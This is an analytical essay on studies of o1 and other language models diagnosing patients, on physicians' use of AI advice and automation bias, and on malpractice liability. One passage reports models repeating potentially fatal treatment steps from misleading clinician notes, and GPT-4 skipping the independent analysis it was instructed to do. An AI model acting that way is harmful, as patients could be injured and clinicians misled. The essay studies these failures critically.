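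Li's objection is weaker for diagnosis. The prompt for the NEJM cases set no limit on how many diagnoses the model could list. On 101 of these cases, o1-preview ranked the right diagnosis first 66.3% of the time and included it in its top ten 81.2% of the time. Li treats the 15-point difference as the benefit of listing many possibilities. But Brodeur and colleagues report that the model beat the doctors from an earlier study on both measures, and listing more possibilities can't make the first one more likely to be right.

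In the emergency department experiment, every reader could list at most five diagnoses, which answers most of the objection there. Li overlooks this limit and writes that o1 put the correct diagnosis "at the top of the differential" for 67.1% of patients at triage. That figure is the share of patients for whom an exact or very close diagnosis appeared anywhere in the five, so o1's first guess was probably right less often. The main text doesn't give the average length of each reader's lists. If the internists often listed only three diagnoses while o1 always listed five, o1 still had a small advantage.

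Li sees the model's advantage across the six experiments as largest where the marking rewards long answers and small or absent where it rewards focused judgement. The cannot-miss diagnoses, one of the examples of focused judgement, don't fit this pattern. The researchers scored that test by counting the dangerous conditions on the list, which rewards only listing more of them, and o1-preview still had no clear advantage. The landmark cases are not a convincing example either, because the model led the doctors by about 20 points, a large difference, though the estimate is imprecise.

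The letter's next complaint is that five of the six experiments took their doctors' scores from earlier publications. Li's introduction to the letter says that those doctors worked on "different cases", but Brodeur and colleagues reused the earlier doctors' cases for the management cases, the landmark cases and several of the others. New graders did score the model's answers, and a slightly more generous pair could have added a few points. That might matter for the landmark cases, where the result was borderline, but a gap of 48 points would require very different grading standards.

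Li argues that o1's lead shrinks as information accumulates, and concludes that the model and doctors were "equivalent at admission". The lead over Physician 1 nearly disappeared, but the lead over Physician 2 grew before it shrank, and was still nine patients at admission. A non-significant difference does not prove equality. At admission, a rough interval runs from o1 being 10 points behind Physician 1 to 15 points ahead.

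The model's lead may have shrunk by chance. Its lead over Physician 1 fell by about nine percentage points between triage and admission, but with 76 patients the margin of error on such a change is up to about 20 points. There is also less room to lead when everyone scores 70% or 80%. The pattern Li describes is plausible and would matter for deciding where to use such a model, but this experiment is too small to establish it.

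### Memorised cases and the graders

Some of the NEJM cases may have been in o1-preview's training data, a problem known as contamination. To check for this, the team compared the model's results on cases from before and after its training cutoff. It was right on 87 of 109 earlier cases (79.8%) and 25 of 34 later ones (73.5%). Gustavo Carneiro told the Science Media Centre that the lack of a significant difference makes contamination unlikely, but that only a prospective study could rule it out.

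That perhaps slightly overstates what the check shows. With only 34 newer cases, the result is compatible with memorisation adding more than 20 points to the score on the older cases, or adding nothing. But even if memorisation did help on the older cases, the model got almost three-quarters of the newer ones right, and it could not have read those in training.

Training-data contamination is not a serious worry for the emergency cases, because the patients' records are private and the researchers cannot release them even to other scientists. The landmark cases have never been public either.

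Rodman and Kanjee graded the lists against final diagnoses they had set themselves. According to the preprint, they settled these diagnoses before the readers received the records, so o1's suggestions could not have influenced them. They also graded blind, and any peculiarity in their diagnoses should have affected all the lists. They often disagreed before discussion, but that is no reason to think o1's lead was inflated, since random grading errors usually make a real gap look smaller. Still, it would have been better to use graders who had no part in setting the diagnoses or designing the study.

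In the experiments on written cases (NEJM, NEJM Healer, Grey Matters and landmark), the doctors' scores already existed, so the graders marked only the model's answers and presumably knew it. That left more room for bias than in the emergency department experiment, which was small but is the fairest comparison in the paper.

### The Mass General Brigham study

Seventeen days before the *Science* paper came out, another group at Harvard-affiliated hospitals in Boston published a seemingly opposite result. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including o1, on 29 written cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models were weakest at differential diagnosis, where they often failed more than 80% of the questions. They were best at naming the final diagnosis when given all the information, and got it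 right more than 90% of the time, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026).

Much of the contradiction comes from the scoring. Each question had several right options, and a model passed only if it chose all of them and no others. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time. It will fail about 80% of such questions, since its chance of getting all ten options right is only about 20% (0.85¹⁰).

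The paper's other results fit this explanation. Every model averaged between 81% and 90% accuracy across all questions. In the team's statistical analysis, accuracy on differential diagnosis was about eight points below the reference category. That gap is a real weakness, but a much smaller one than "fails 80% of the time" suggests.

The Bond score used in the *Science* study is more lenient than Rao and colleagues' rule about missing alternatives and far-fetched suggestions. A list that puts the patient's actual condition first but leaves out one reasonable alternative and includes one far-fetched suggestion gets a 5 on the Bond scale and fails under Rao and colleagues' rule. A model could easily do well in one study and badly in the other with the same list.

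Marc Succi, the study's corresponding author, defends the stricter approach in Medical Economics. The differential diagnosis determines which tests a doctor orders, so a bad suggestion wastes money and time, and a stroke patient might lose an hour while someone pursues it. This is a good reason to penalise extra diagnoses, and Li has the same concern about needless tests. But if only perfect answers pass, one harmless extra suggestion counts the same as a disastrous one.

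Succi also says the models "still cannot reason with limited information the way a doctor can". The study can't support that comparison because no doctors took part, and Rao and colleagues write that they did not design it to compare models with clinicians. An emergency physician who deliberately lists rare dangers might fail most of the questions too. The team also left optional reasoning settings off, and a single medical student marked each answer. But the cases are publicly available, so some models may have been trained on them.

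One other test compared o1 with doctors, and o1 did worse. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used questions written to expose a model that sticks to familiar patterns. o1 got 48% right, and five physicians averaged 66%. Because the researchers chose problems they expected models to struggle with, the 18-point difference is not a general measure of the gap between o1 and doctors, and neither is the 55-point difference on Grey Matters. But the result shows that a model can do better than doctors on ordinary cases and worse on cases where the obvious answer is wrong.

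### Newer models on real emergency records

A recent test of diagnosis on real emergency records was less favorable to language models than the *Science* study. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyDx*, built a benchmark from 154,834 emergency visits that ended in admission, and used 6,975 of them for testing. The visits come from MIMIC-IV, a research database of patients at Beth Israel, the hospital in the *Science* study. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both much newer than o1. They diagnosed patients from the information available up to admission, and another language model matched their diagnoses with those recorded for the visit. The main scores count only recorded diagnoses that the evidence available by admission fully supported.

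The models were much better at finding diagnoses stated in the record than at inferring them. About 43% of the supported diagnoses appeared there word for word, and models without special training found between 37% and 65% of these. They found between 3% and 31% of the diagnoses they had to infer. These ranges include some small medical models, so they don't show how the best general models would compare with o1. A clinician also diagnosed 1,000 of the visits from the same information. No model matched this clinician's balance between catching time-critical conditions and avoiding false alarms.

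This is closer than a Bond score to what emergency physicians care about, although it involved only one clinician rather than two. The benchmark also treats only the diagnoses the hospital billed for as correct, and its main score penalises every other suggestion, however reasonable.

A small model that the researchers trained on the hospital's own records scored 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of diagnoses found with the share of suggestions that were right. The best model without that training scored 0.40. Given only basic details about the patient and the main complaint, the small model still scored 0.34, about the same as a leading model with the whole record. It probably did well because it had learned what this hospital tends to write down, not because it was better at diagnosis. But those recording habits don't explain the whole result, because copying the diagnoses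 of the most similar earlier patient scored only 0.13.

Here too, the result depended on how many suggestions the researchers allowed. The leading models did better when they could give many, but the small trained model was competitive when each model could give only one.

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* asked seven models to judge how urgent each case was from the records of 39,375 emergency patients in Thessaloniki, Greece. DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best, choosing the same level as the emergency physicians for 61.7% of patients. The faster version of GPT-5 did poorly. The study counted the physicians' decisions as correct, so no model could have outscored them, and some of the disagreements may have been the physicians' mistakes. The results are a reason not to assume that a newer model with a good diagnostic score is also good at triage.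 The 61.7% isn't comparable to o1's 67%, which measured diagnostic accuracy rather than agreement on urgency.

### Which patients, and which hospitals

An average can also hide the patients for whom a model does worst. Xing complained to the Science Media Centre that the *Science* paper has no analysis of where o1 fails. Xing said it "remains entirely unknown" whether its errors might be concentrated among elderly patients, people who don't speak English or those with unusual symptoms. At triage, o1 missed the diagnosis for 25 patients, too few to divide into groups and draw firm conclusions. The researchers could still have described these patients, particularly any whom both internists diagnosed correctly.

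Larger studies disagree about how a patient's age affects accuracy. In the EarlyDx test, every system did worse as patients got older. Rao and colleagues found no significant effect of age or sex on accuracy, and their models' failure rates were highest for young and middle-aged adults. Their 29 cases were written for teaching, so EarlyDx's evidence from real records deserves more weight. Older patients tend to have more illnesses at once, which makes diagnosis harder for doctors too. The effect of age on o1's advantage depends on whether the model's accuracy falls faster with age than a doctor's does, which neither study shows.

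Aldo Faisal doubts that the results apply outside Boston. He told the Science Media Centre that good results there reveal little about how a model would handle, for instance, a 78-year-old with a head injury in London. He concludes that the UK and Europe need open models trained on their own patients' data, and he declared an interest in Nightingale AI, which is meant to be such a model. Brodeur and colleagues also say that results may vary by location. But Faisal's example changes the type of patient as well as the location. A patient with a head injury might well fall outside the study even in Boston, since it covered only people admitted to general medicine or medical intensive care.

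Some evidence comes from a very different hospital. In *Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis* (2026), Wei, Jiang and colleagues gave the records of 154 emergency patients in Hangzhou, China, to five models and 15 junior emergency doctors. The doctors had three to five years' experience, and each diagnosed about ten patients. Two senior emergency physicians gave two points for a correct main diagnosis and one for a partly correct one. The doctors earned 77.5% of the possible points, GPT-4o and Grok 3 earned 86%, and DeepSeek-V3 earned 90%. The other two models also scored higher than the doctors, but not significantly.

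The lead looks larger if only fully correct diagnoses count. DeepSeek-V3's diagnosis was fully correct for 83.1% of patients and the doctors' for 61.5%, a gap of almost 22 points. The record already included the examination, test results and scans, so the models kept their lead even when information was plentiful, whereas Li's reading of the Boston data might suggest it would disappear.

The Hangzhou result makes it less likely that o1's lead was peculiar to one American hospital or two particular internists. But it is only partial support. None of the five models was o1, and the doctors were junior. Wei and colleagues also reorganised the records into a standard structure before anyone read them, and excluded patients whose records were incomplete. Half the patients were 45 or younger, so the study is of little help with Faisal's 78-year-old. Respiratory illness was the only disease group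 in which any model had a significant advantage, and only two of the five did.

### What would settle the size of the gap

The easiest next step would be for Brodeur and colleagues to publish how often o1 was right and each internist wrong, and how often the reverse happened, at all three touchpoints. This needs no new patients, because they already have each reader's grade for every patient. They could also report how often each reader's first diagnosis was correct and how many diagnoses each one listed. These figures would show whether o1's lead over Physician 1 is reliable and whether longer lists contributed to it.

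A precise estimate would take a larger study. If a model and a doctor disagree on about 30% of patients, it takes roughly 450 patients to measure a ten-point lead to within five points either way. The study would also need a couple of dozen doctors, including emergency physicians, with several reading each record to show how much doctors vary. It should run current models more than once on each patient, because a hospital would get the bad runs as well as the good ones.

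The model and the physicians should list the same number of diagnoses, and graders who did not set the reference answers should mark the lists. They could report one score for whether the right diagnosis is on the list and another for dangerous omissions and suggestions likely to lead to needless tests. A lead on both scores would show a real advantage, since a model that leads only on the first may just be suggesting more. Running the same protocol in several hospitals, with enough older patients and non-English speakers to analyse separately, would address Xing and Faisal's concerns far better than another average score from Boston.

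## Whether doctors decide better with the model's help

Even if the model were much better than doctors, patients would benefit little if their doctors ignored its correct advice or followed its wrong advice. The *Science* study tested o1 alone, but two of its six experiments reused cases and scores from randomised trials in which some doctors could use GPT-4. Rodman, Kanjee and Horvitz worked on both the trials and the *Science* paper.

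### Two trials with GPT-4

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors an hour to work through as many as they could of the six landmark cases that o1-preview later attempted (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Forty-four were internists, five were emergency physicians and one was a family doctor, and almost half were still residents. All 50 could use their usual reference works and internet search, and 25 of them, chosen at random, could also use GPT-4.

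For each case, the doctors wrote down three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The graders did not know which doctors had used GPT-4. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The researchers also gave GPT-4 the cases themselves, and its median score was 92%.

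The management trial had a better result for doctors using GPT-4. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024; journal version 2025), Goh, Gallo and colleagues recruited 92 doctors, 18 of them in emergency medicine, to work through the five Grey Matters cases, and gave half of them GPT-4. The *Science* paper quotes median scores of 41% for doctors with GPT-4, 34% for doctors without it and 42% for GPT-4 alone. These look low because the marking scheme gave points for every answer that a panel of experts considered reasonable, so 40% is not a failing grade.

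The estimated benefit for doctors was 6.5 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.2. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers could explain some of this benefit, and Allen Li objects to the marking scheme for the same reason.

### Does an equal score mean deference?

Wei Xing told the Science Media Centre that the management scores suggest doctors "may unconsciously defer to the AI's answer rather than thinking independently". The scores fit that reading, because a doctor who copied everything from GPT-4 would score about the same as GPT-4. They also fit a doctor who thought carefully about its suggestions, took the good ones and made a few mistakes.

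Suppose, for example, that a model is right for 67 of 100 patients and a doctor for 55, as o1 and the better internist were at triage. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the doctor is right equally often whether the model is right or wrong. Then both are right for 37 patients, only the model for 30, only the doctor for 18, and neither for 15. If the doctor sees the model's answer and can switch to it, the result can change only for the 48 patients for whom only one of them is right.

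If the doctor switches to the model's correct diagnosis in a share *a* of the 30 cases, and gives up a correct diagnosis for the model's wrong one in a share *b* of the 18, then the doctor with the model's help diagnoses 55 + 30*a* − 18*b* patients correctly.

The model's errors and the doctor's probably overlap, because some patients are hard for everyone. The last column of the table therefore assumes that both are right about 46 patients, only the model about 21, only the doctor about 9, and neither about 24. The formula becomes 55 + 21*a* − 9*b*.

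| How the doctor responds | Switches when the model is right (*a*) | Switches when the model is wrong (*b*) | Team correct, independent errors | Team correct, overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0% | 0% | 55 | 55 |
| Rarely switches | 20% | 10% | 59 | 58 |
| Always switches | 100% | 100% | 67 | 67 |
| Switches selectively | 60% | 33% | 67 | 65 |
| Switches mostly to wrong answers | 30% | 70% | 51 | 55 |
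| Always knows who is right | 100% | 0% | 85 | 76 |

If errors are independent, a doctor who always switches to the model's answer and one who switches selectively both score 67, the same as the model. Xing's explanation describes the doctor who always switches, but the average score fits either one. The difference would matter if the model got worse, because the first doctor's score would fall as much as the model's, while the second might catch some of the new errors.

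The example treats each opinion as a single diagnosis. The doctors who read the cases in Boston listed up to five, so they could have added the model's suggestion without dropping any of their own, though that would have meant more tests. Nobody can say which column is closer to the truth until Brodeur and colleagues publish how often o1 and the internists were wrong on the same cases.

To separate deference from useful help, researchers need to record the doctor's answer before any advice, the advice, and the final answer. They can then calculate *a* and *b* directly. For open-ended questions like the management cases, they could count how many of the model's good and bad suggestions doctors adopted, and how many of their own good ideas they kept. Some of the advice should be deliberately wrong, because a good model makes too few mistakes to test whether doctors reject bad advice. To test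 whether doctors defer "unconsciously", as Xing put it, researchers also need to measure whether the doctors realised how much the advice had changed their answers.

The management trial has none of this, because the doctors with GPT-4 could use it from the start. Its marking scheme also took no points off for copying a bad suggestion, which made deference look harmless. The doctors with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case, which is slight evidence that they weren't just copying. Goh and colleagues suggest that using GPT-4 may have worked as a "time out" in which the doctors thought more about the patient, but they could also have spent the extra time reading long answers before copying them.

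### Doctors who don't use good advice

Doctors in the diagnosis trial scored 76% with GPT-4 available, well below the roughly 92% expected if they had generally deferred to it. All 22 doctors whose transcripts survived had used it, so the gap wasn't simply due to doctors leaving it closed. This looks like the opposite of Xing's problem, with doctors getting good advice and failing to act on it.

The doctors may not have received the same advice from GPT-4 as the researchers did. The researchers refined their prompt over several attempts and gave GPT-4 the whole case along with the questions. The doctors wrote their own prompts, and nine of the 25 had used such a chatbot at most once before. A doctor who types in two symptoms and asks a narrow question will get a worse answer than someone who pastes in the full history. The paper's results include how many doctors consulted GPT-4, but not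 how much of each case they typed in. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, lists poor prompting, anchoring on a first impression and dismissing correct suggestions as possible explanations, and notes that the trial tested none of them.

The marking scheme probably also widened the gap. Only two of the 19 points for each case were for the final diagnosis. Fifteen were for naming three plausible diagnoses and giving the evidence for and against them, which a language model will do thoroughly every time but a busy doctor may not. On the final diagnosis alone, the odds of a better answer were 1.4 times as high with GPT-4, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 2.8. This result is compatible with either a useful improvement in diagnosis or no improvement.

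In a newer experiment, reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 doctors who treat skin conditions 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches textbooks and guidelines and shows the passages it relies on. They judged whether those passages supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

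Doctors who were wrong switched 64% of the time when CORA was right, and doctors who were right gave up their answer 35% of the time when CORA was wrong. At those rates, the doctor in the worked example would be right on 68 patients if errors were independent and 65 if they overlapped. Both are improvements on 55, but neither is better than always following the model's answer, and the doctors who used CORA did no better than CORA alone.

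The doctors in this experiment made more errors by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. They kept a wrong answer 61 times when the right one was on the screen, nearly three times as often as they changed a right answer to a wrong one. They were about equally bad at both kinds of decision, but CORA was right far more often than it was wrong, so they had more chances to reject good advice.

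Some of the improvement may come from considering the question a second time, since every doctor answered twice and Chanda and colleagues had no group that reconsidered without help. Doctors can also change their answers more easily on exam-style questions than on a ward, where they may already have started treatment and told the family what is wrong.

### Doctors shown wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a mid-2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to look at ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

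The doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (interval 8 to 20). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT.

Only three of the six cases contained errors, so an average drop of 14 points may mean a drop of about 28 points on those cases, assuming the other three were unaffected. That is a lot for doctors who had just learned to be sceptical of AI. But both groups had AI advice, so part of the difference comes from correct recommendations that only one group saw. A doctor in the other group who spotted and ignored every error would still have missed that help. The trial shows that bad advice leads to worse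 decisions than good advice, but without a group working alone, it can't show how much worse bad advice is than none.

Chanda and colleagues found that doctors were much more likely to follow CORA's wrong advice when they thought a source supported it. Doctors kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the displayed passages supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Perceived support also helped when CORA was right: 77% of doctors switched to its answer when they thought a passage supported it, compared with 34% when they thought none did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so the questions with convincing passages may have been harder in other ways. Hospitals often treat citations as a safeguard, but the doctors here seem to have taken a passage on the right topic as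 proof of the answer.

A Spanish experiment shows that doctors who agree with an AI's wrong answer aren't always deferring to it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the others, it ran in the background but the doctor could not see it. The doctor's top three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant visible and 62.3% with it hidden.

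When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden, presumably because the same symptoms had misled both. Roughly two-thirds of the matches would therefore have happened anyway, and the remaining difference could be chance (P = 0.09). The matches with hidden suggestions also support the assumption that human and machine errors overlap. The doctors had no reference works in either condition, which probably made the assistant look more helpful, and at least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes it.

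The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and who is accountable. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no sign that doctors had copied the AI's content into their notes. A doctor responsible for the patient may check the AI's output more carefully than a volunteer with six cases to finish, but may check less carefully when the waiting room is full.

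### Who should answer first

The disappointing diagnosis trial led some of the same researchers to change how doctors and GPT-4 worked together. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 70 doctors, nearly all internists, used a customised version of GPT-4 on the earlier trial's six cases, with the same marking scheme. The doctors had to paste the whole case into it, and the person running the session showed them how.

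The researchers randomly assigned the sessions to one of two arrangements. In the first, 43 doctors wrote down their own answers, then pasted them into GPT-4 along with the case. GPT-4 produced its own analysis, set out where this agreed and disagreed with the doctor's answers, and criticised both. In the second, the other 27 doctors saw GPT-4's analysis before giving their answers.

Doctors scored 75% on their own, 82% when they answered before GPT-4 and 85% when GPT-4 answered first. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%. It had done about as well alone in 2024 on the same cases, so a better model is unlikely to explain why its help made a difference this time. Everett and colleagues credit the new way of working. That is plausible, but the trial can't separate the effect of pasting in the full case from the effect of the structured comparison, and these doctors had more experience with chatbots than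 those in 2024.

The 75% also came from the initial answers of the doctors who later consulted GPT-4, so some of their improvement could have come from taking a second look, as with CORA. After these doctors consulted GPT-4, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Recording their own judgement before seeing GPT-4's answer gave doctors no advantage, though this order is supposed to protect against automation bias. The overall difference between the two orders could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw GPT-4's answer first did 8.9 points better, with an interval from 1 to 16.

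This is not surprising with a model that scores about 90% on the cases. Its influence usually helps doctors, so any design that makes them more independent will lower their scores. An independent first answer should be most useful when the model is wrong, but the researchers planted no errors. At triage, where o1 missed a third of the diagnoses, answering first might help more than it hurts. An experiment that compared both orders with correct and incorrect advice would test this.

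Having the doctor answer first has another drawback. GPT-4 was told to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggest it often didn't. The researchers checked 29 cases from each group. GPT-4's own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where it had seen them, but included all three of a comparable doctor's diagnoses in only 3% of the cases where it hadn't. *From Tool to Teammate*, the 2025 preprint by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, adds that in 10% of cases where the doctor answered first, GPT-4 left out the comparison it was supposed to display.

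A larger test suggests that this problem is common, although some newer models resist it well. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 61 NEJM cases, using various settings to make 21 versions. Each version was given the case alone, then with an expert's notes, then with notes attributed to a doctor who had missed the diagnosis. No doctors took part in the conversations.

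The expert's notes raised the share of lists containing the right diagnosis by an average of 20 percentage points, partly because the models could copy the diagnosis from the notes. The misleading notes lowered that share by an average of 5 points. It fell by almost 30 points for GPT-4o but barely fell for Gemini 3 Pro. The misleading notes also recommended some harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that reviewers thought could kill a patient, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11%.

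Lopez and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the model that the doctor was unsure recovered the accuracy lost to misleading notes in the three models they tested, without losing the benefit of good notes. They also ran each case 20 times and kept a harmful step only if it appeared in more than half of the runs. Across all the models, this cut how often they repeated potentially fatal steps from 32% to 5%. Running a model 20 times costs more, but a hospital could afford it for the patients at greatest risk.

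Given these results, the safest version of Rodman's proposed error flag may hide the doctor's diagnosis from the model until the model has produced its own list of possible diagnoses. At admission, this would require removing the team's assessment and plan from the record before the model reads it. Some clues would remain. For example, an order for a scan of the lungs' blood vessels shows that somebody suspects a clot.

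The benefit will vary even with a good design. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites 2026 meta-analyses in which doctors using a language model did better on average than doctors alone on several measures of diagnosis. The benefit differed by model, study design and type of case, and the analyses found substantial risks of bias, including journals' tendency to publish favourable results.

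## Who is responsible when the AI is wrong

Even a good AI system will sometimes lead a doctor to a wrong decision that harms a patient. Rodman told the *Guardian* that no formal framework for accountability exists yet, and no general rule in the US divides the blame between a doctor, a hospital and the company behind an AI model. But ordinary medical negligence law still applies, and it usually starts with whoever treated the patient.

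Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, said in October 2026 that in most states healthcare providers "are the liable party should something go wrong with a patient", whether or not AI is involved. He also described a "standoff" between hospitals and the leading AI companies over who will be responsible for systems that act more independently (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*).

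Suppose a patient with chest pain from an aortic dissection arrives at an American emergency department where o1 reads the triage notes. In one version, o1 suggests a pulmonary embolism, and the doctor follows that suggestion and gives a blood thinner, which makes the bleeding worse. In another, o1 lists dissection, but the doctor overrides it, diagnoses acid reflux and orders no scan. In both versions, the patient dies and the family sues.

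### What a court would ask of the doctor

The family has to show that the doctor owed the patient a duty of care, breached it, and caused the death by doing so. The breach is usually the hardest part to prove. It depends on the standard of care, roughly what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done with the resources available. Here the comparison would be with other emergency physicians, whom the *Science* study did not include.

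If the doctor followed o1, the court would ask whether a competent emergency physician would have given a blood thinner on that evidence without a scan. If the answer is no, "the AI suggested it" is a weak defence, because following an AI's advice is not yet part of the standard of care.

If the doctor overrode o1, liability depends on the patient's symptoms. A doctor who ignored obvious signs of dissection was negligent, whatever o1's diagnosis. But if most competent doctors would also have diagnosed reflux, the law has traditionally protected the doctor, even though o1 was right. Many courts also protect doctors who follow a "respectable minority" of their profession.

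This gives doctors a reason to stick to their original plan and use AI only to confirm it, which would waste much of the value of a second opinion.

The standard may be changing. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, approved its first restatement of malpractice law. Medical Economics (2025) describes it as a move away from customary practice and towards reasonable care. A jury applying that standard might find it unreasonable to ignore a warning about dissection, even if few hospitals had a system that gave such warnings.

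*Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) says legal scholars have also raised the possibility that, as the tools improve, failing to consult one could itself become malpractice. It advises doctors to record their reasons whenever they accept or reject a tool's suggestion.

The family must also prove causation. A dissection can kill even with prompt surgery, so the doctor might argue that a scan would not have saved the patient. If the doctor followed o1, it may be unclear whether o1 made any difference. In the Spanish experiment with simulated patients, doctors who could not see the AI's suggestion often made the same wrong diagnosis as the AI. A developer could use that result to argue that the doctor would have made the same mistake without o1.

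### The hospital and the developer

A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of doctors it employs. Many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, but a hospital may still be liable if it presented the doctor as its own and the patient relied on that.

The family could also argue that the hospital itself was negligent. Hospitals have to check doctors' competence before letting them practise, and typically again every two years. A lawyer could argue that a hospital should do the same for an AI system, by reviewing its known errors before buying it and checking its performance afterwards. If courts accept the comparison, a hospital that installed o1 without knowing which kinds of patients it tends to misdiagnose would have a weak defence. Courts are less likely to expect a hospital to supervise every suggestion as it appears, since they rarely expect hospitals to supervise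 every decision a doctor makes.

An older case about jaw implants, *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, is a partial guide. A New Mexico appeals court refused to hold the hospital strictly liable for a defective implant that the doctor had chosen, but left open whether the hospital should have investigated the implant's safety. When a hospital installs an AI system for all its doctors, the hospital makes the choice, which seems to strengthen the argument that it has a duty to investigate the system's safety.

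The family could sue the developer for negligence or product liability. Product liability is often strict, which means a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The defect can be in the product's design, manufacture, or instructions and warnings.

The law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* that courts have been reluctant to treat standalone software as a product, especially when it only gives information or advice. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, the software licence made the clinic responsible for interpreting scans and making diagnoses. The court therefore held that the developer owed no duty of care on those matters, even though the patient had no say in the licence.

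Developers of chatbots that the public uses directly are more exposed to liability. In May 2025 a federal court allowed a claim against Character Technologies to go ahead on the basis that a chatbot can be a product. The parties settled in January 2026, before any appeal.

The doctor's presence may help the developer in another way. Drug companies can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor, whom the law calls a "learned intermediary". Etkin and Joralemon think this rule may also protect an AI developer when a doctor reviews the system's advice, but not when a chatbot advises a patient directly. If so, the arrangement Rodman and Manrai prefer for safety would also make the developer harder to sue in the chest pain case.

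Neel Guha, then a law and computer science student at Stanford, and a colleague studied 51 malpractice cases that blamed AI or other software for a physical injury (Kusterbeck, 2024, *Malpractice Claims Involving AI Tools Are Emerging*). But Hogan Lovells finds little case law on how to divide liability when an AI tool is involved, and no clear approach to claims against developers.

### How jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

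Most malpractice cases settle before trial, so researchers have used invented cases to see how jurors might react. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment in which a representative sample of US adults was told about a patient with ovarian cancer. An approved AI system recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose or five times that dose, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

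Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with Americans and Germans. They included German doctors because courts there rely heavily on independent medical experts instead of juries. The table gives the average ratings, and a higher number means less blame. (The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

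| AI's advice and doctor's response | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Standard dose, rejected | Unusual | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

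The top two rows describe the same treatment and differ only in whether the AI agreed with it. In 2020, participants rated the doctor 1.2 points more favorably when it did. For American participants in both years, the AI's agreement mattered more than whether the dose was standard. For German adults, whether the dose was standard mattered slightly more.

By 2023, having the AI agree with an American doctor helped the doctor by only about 0.4 points, less than in the first experiment. The two studies recruited people differently, so the drop may not reflect a change in public opinion, but it suggests that the first experiment was a poor guide to the size of the effect. Both studies were about treatment, and neither included expert witnesses or discussion among jurors.

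Experiments on missed diagnoses are closer to the chest pain case. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed something on a scan. In one scenario, the radiologist overlooked bleeding in the brain. When no AI was involved, 56% of participants sided with the patient. The share fell to 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and rose to almost 75% when the AI had found it.

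Telling participants about the AI's mistakes helped the radiologist's case. Only a third sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed and participants learned how often its "all clear" results were wrong.

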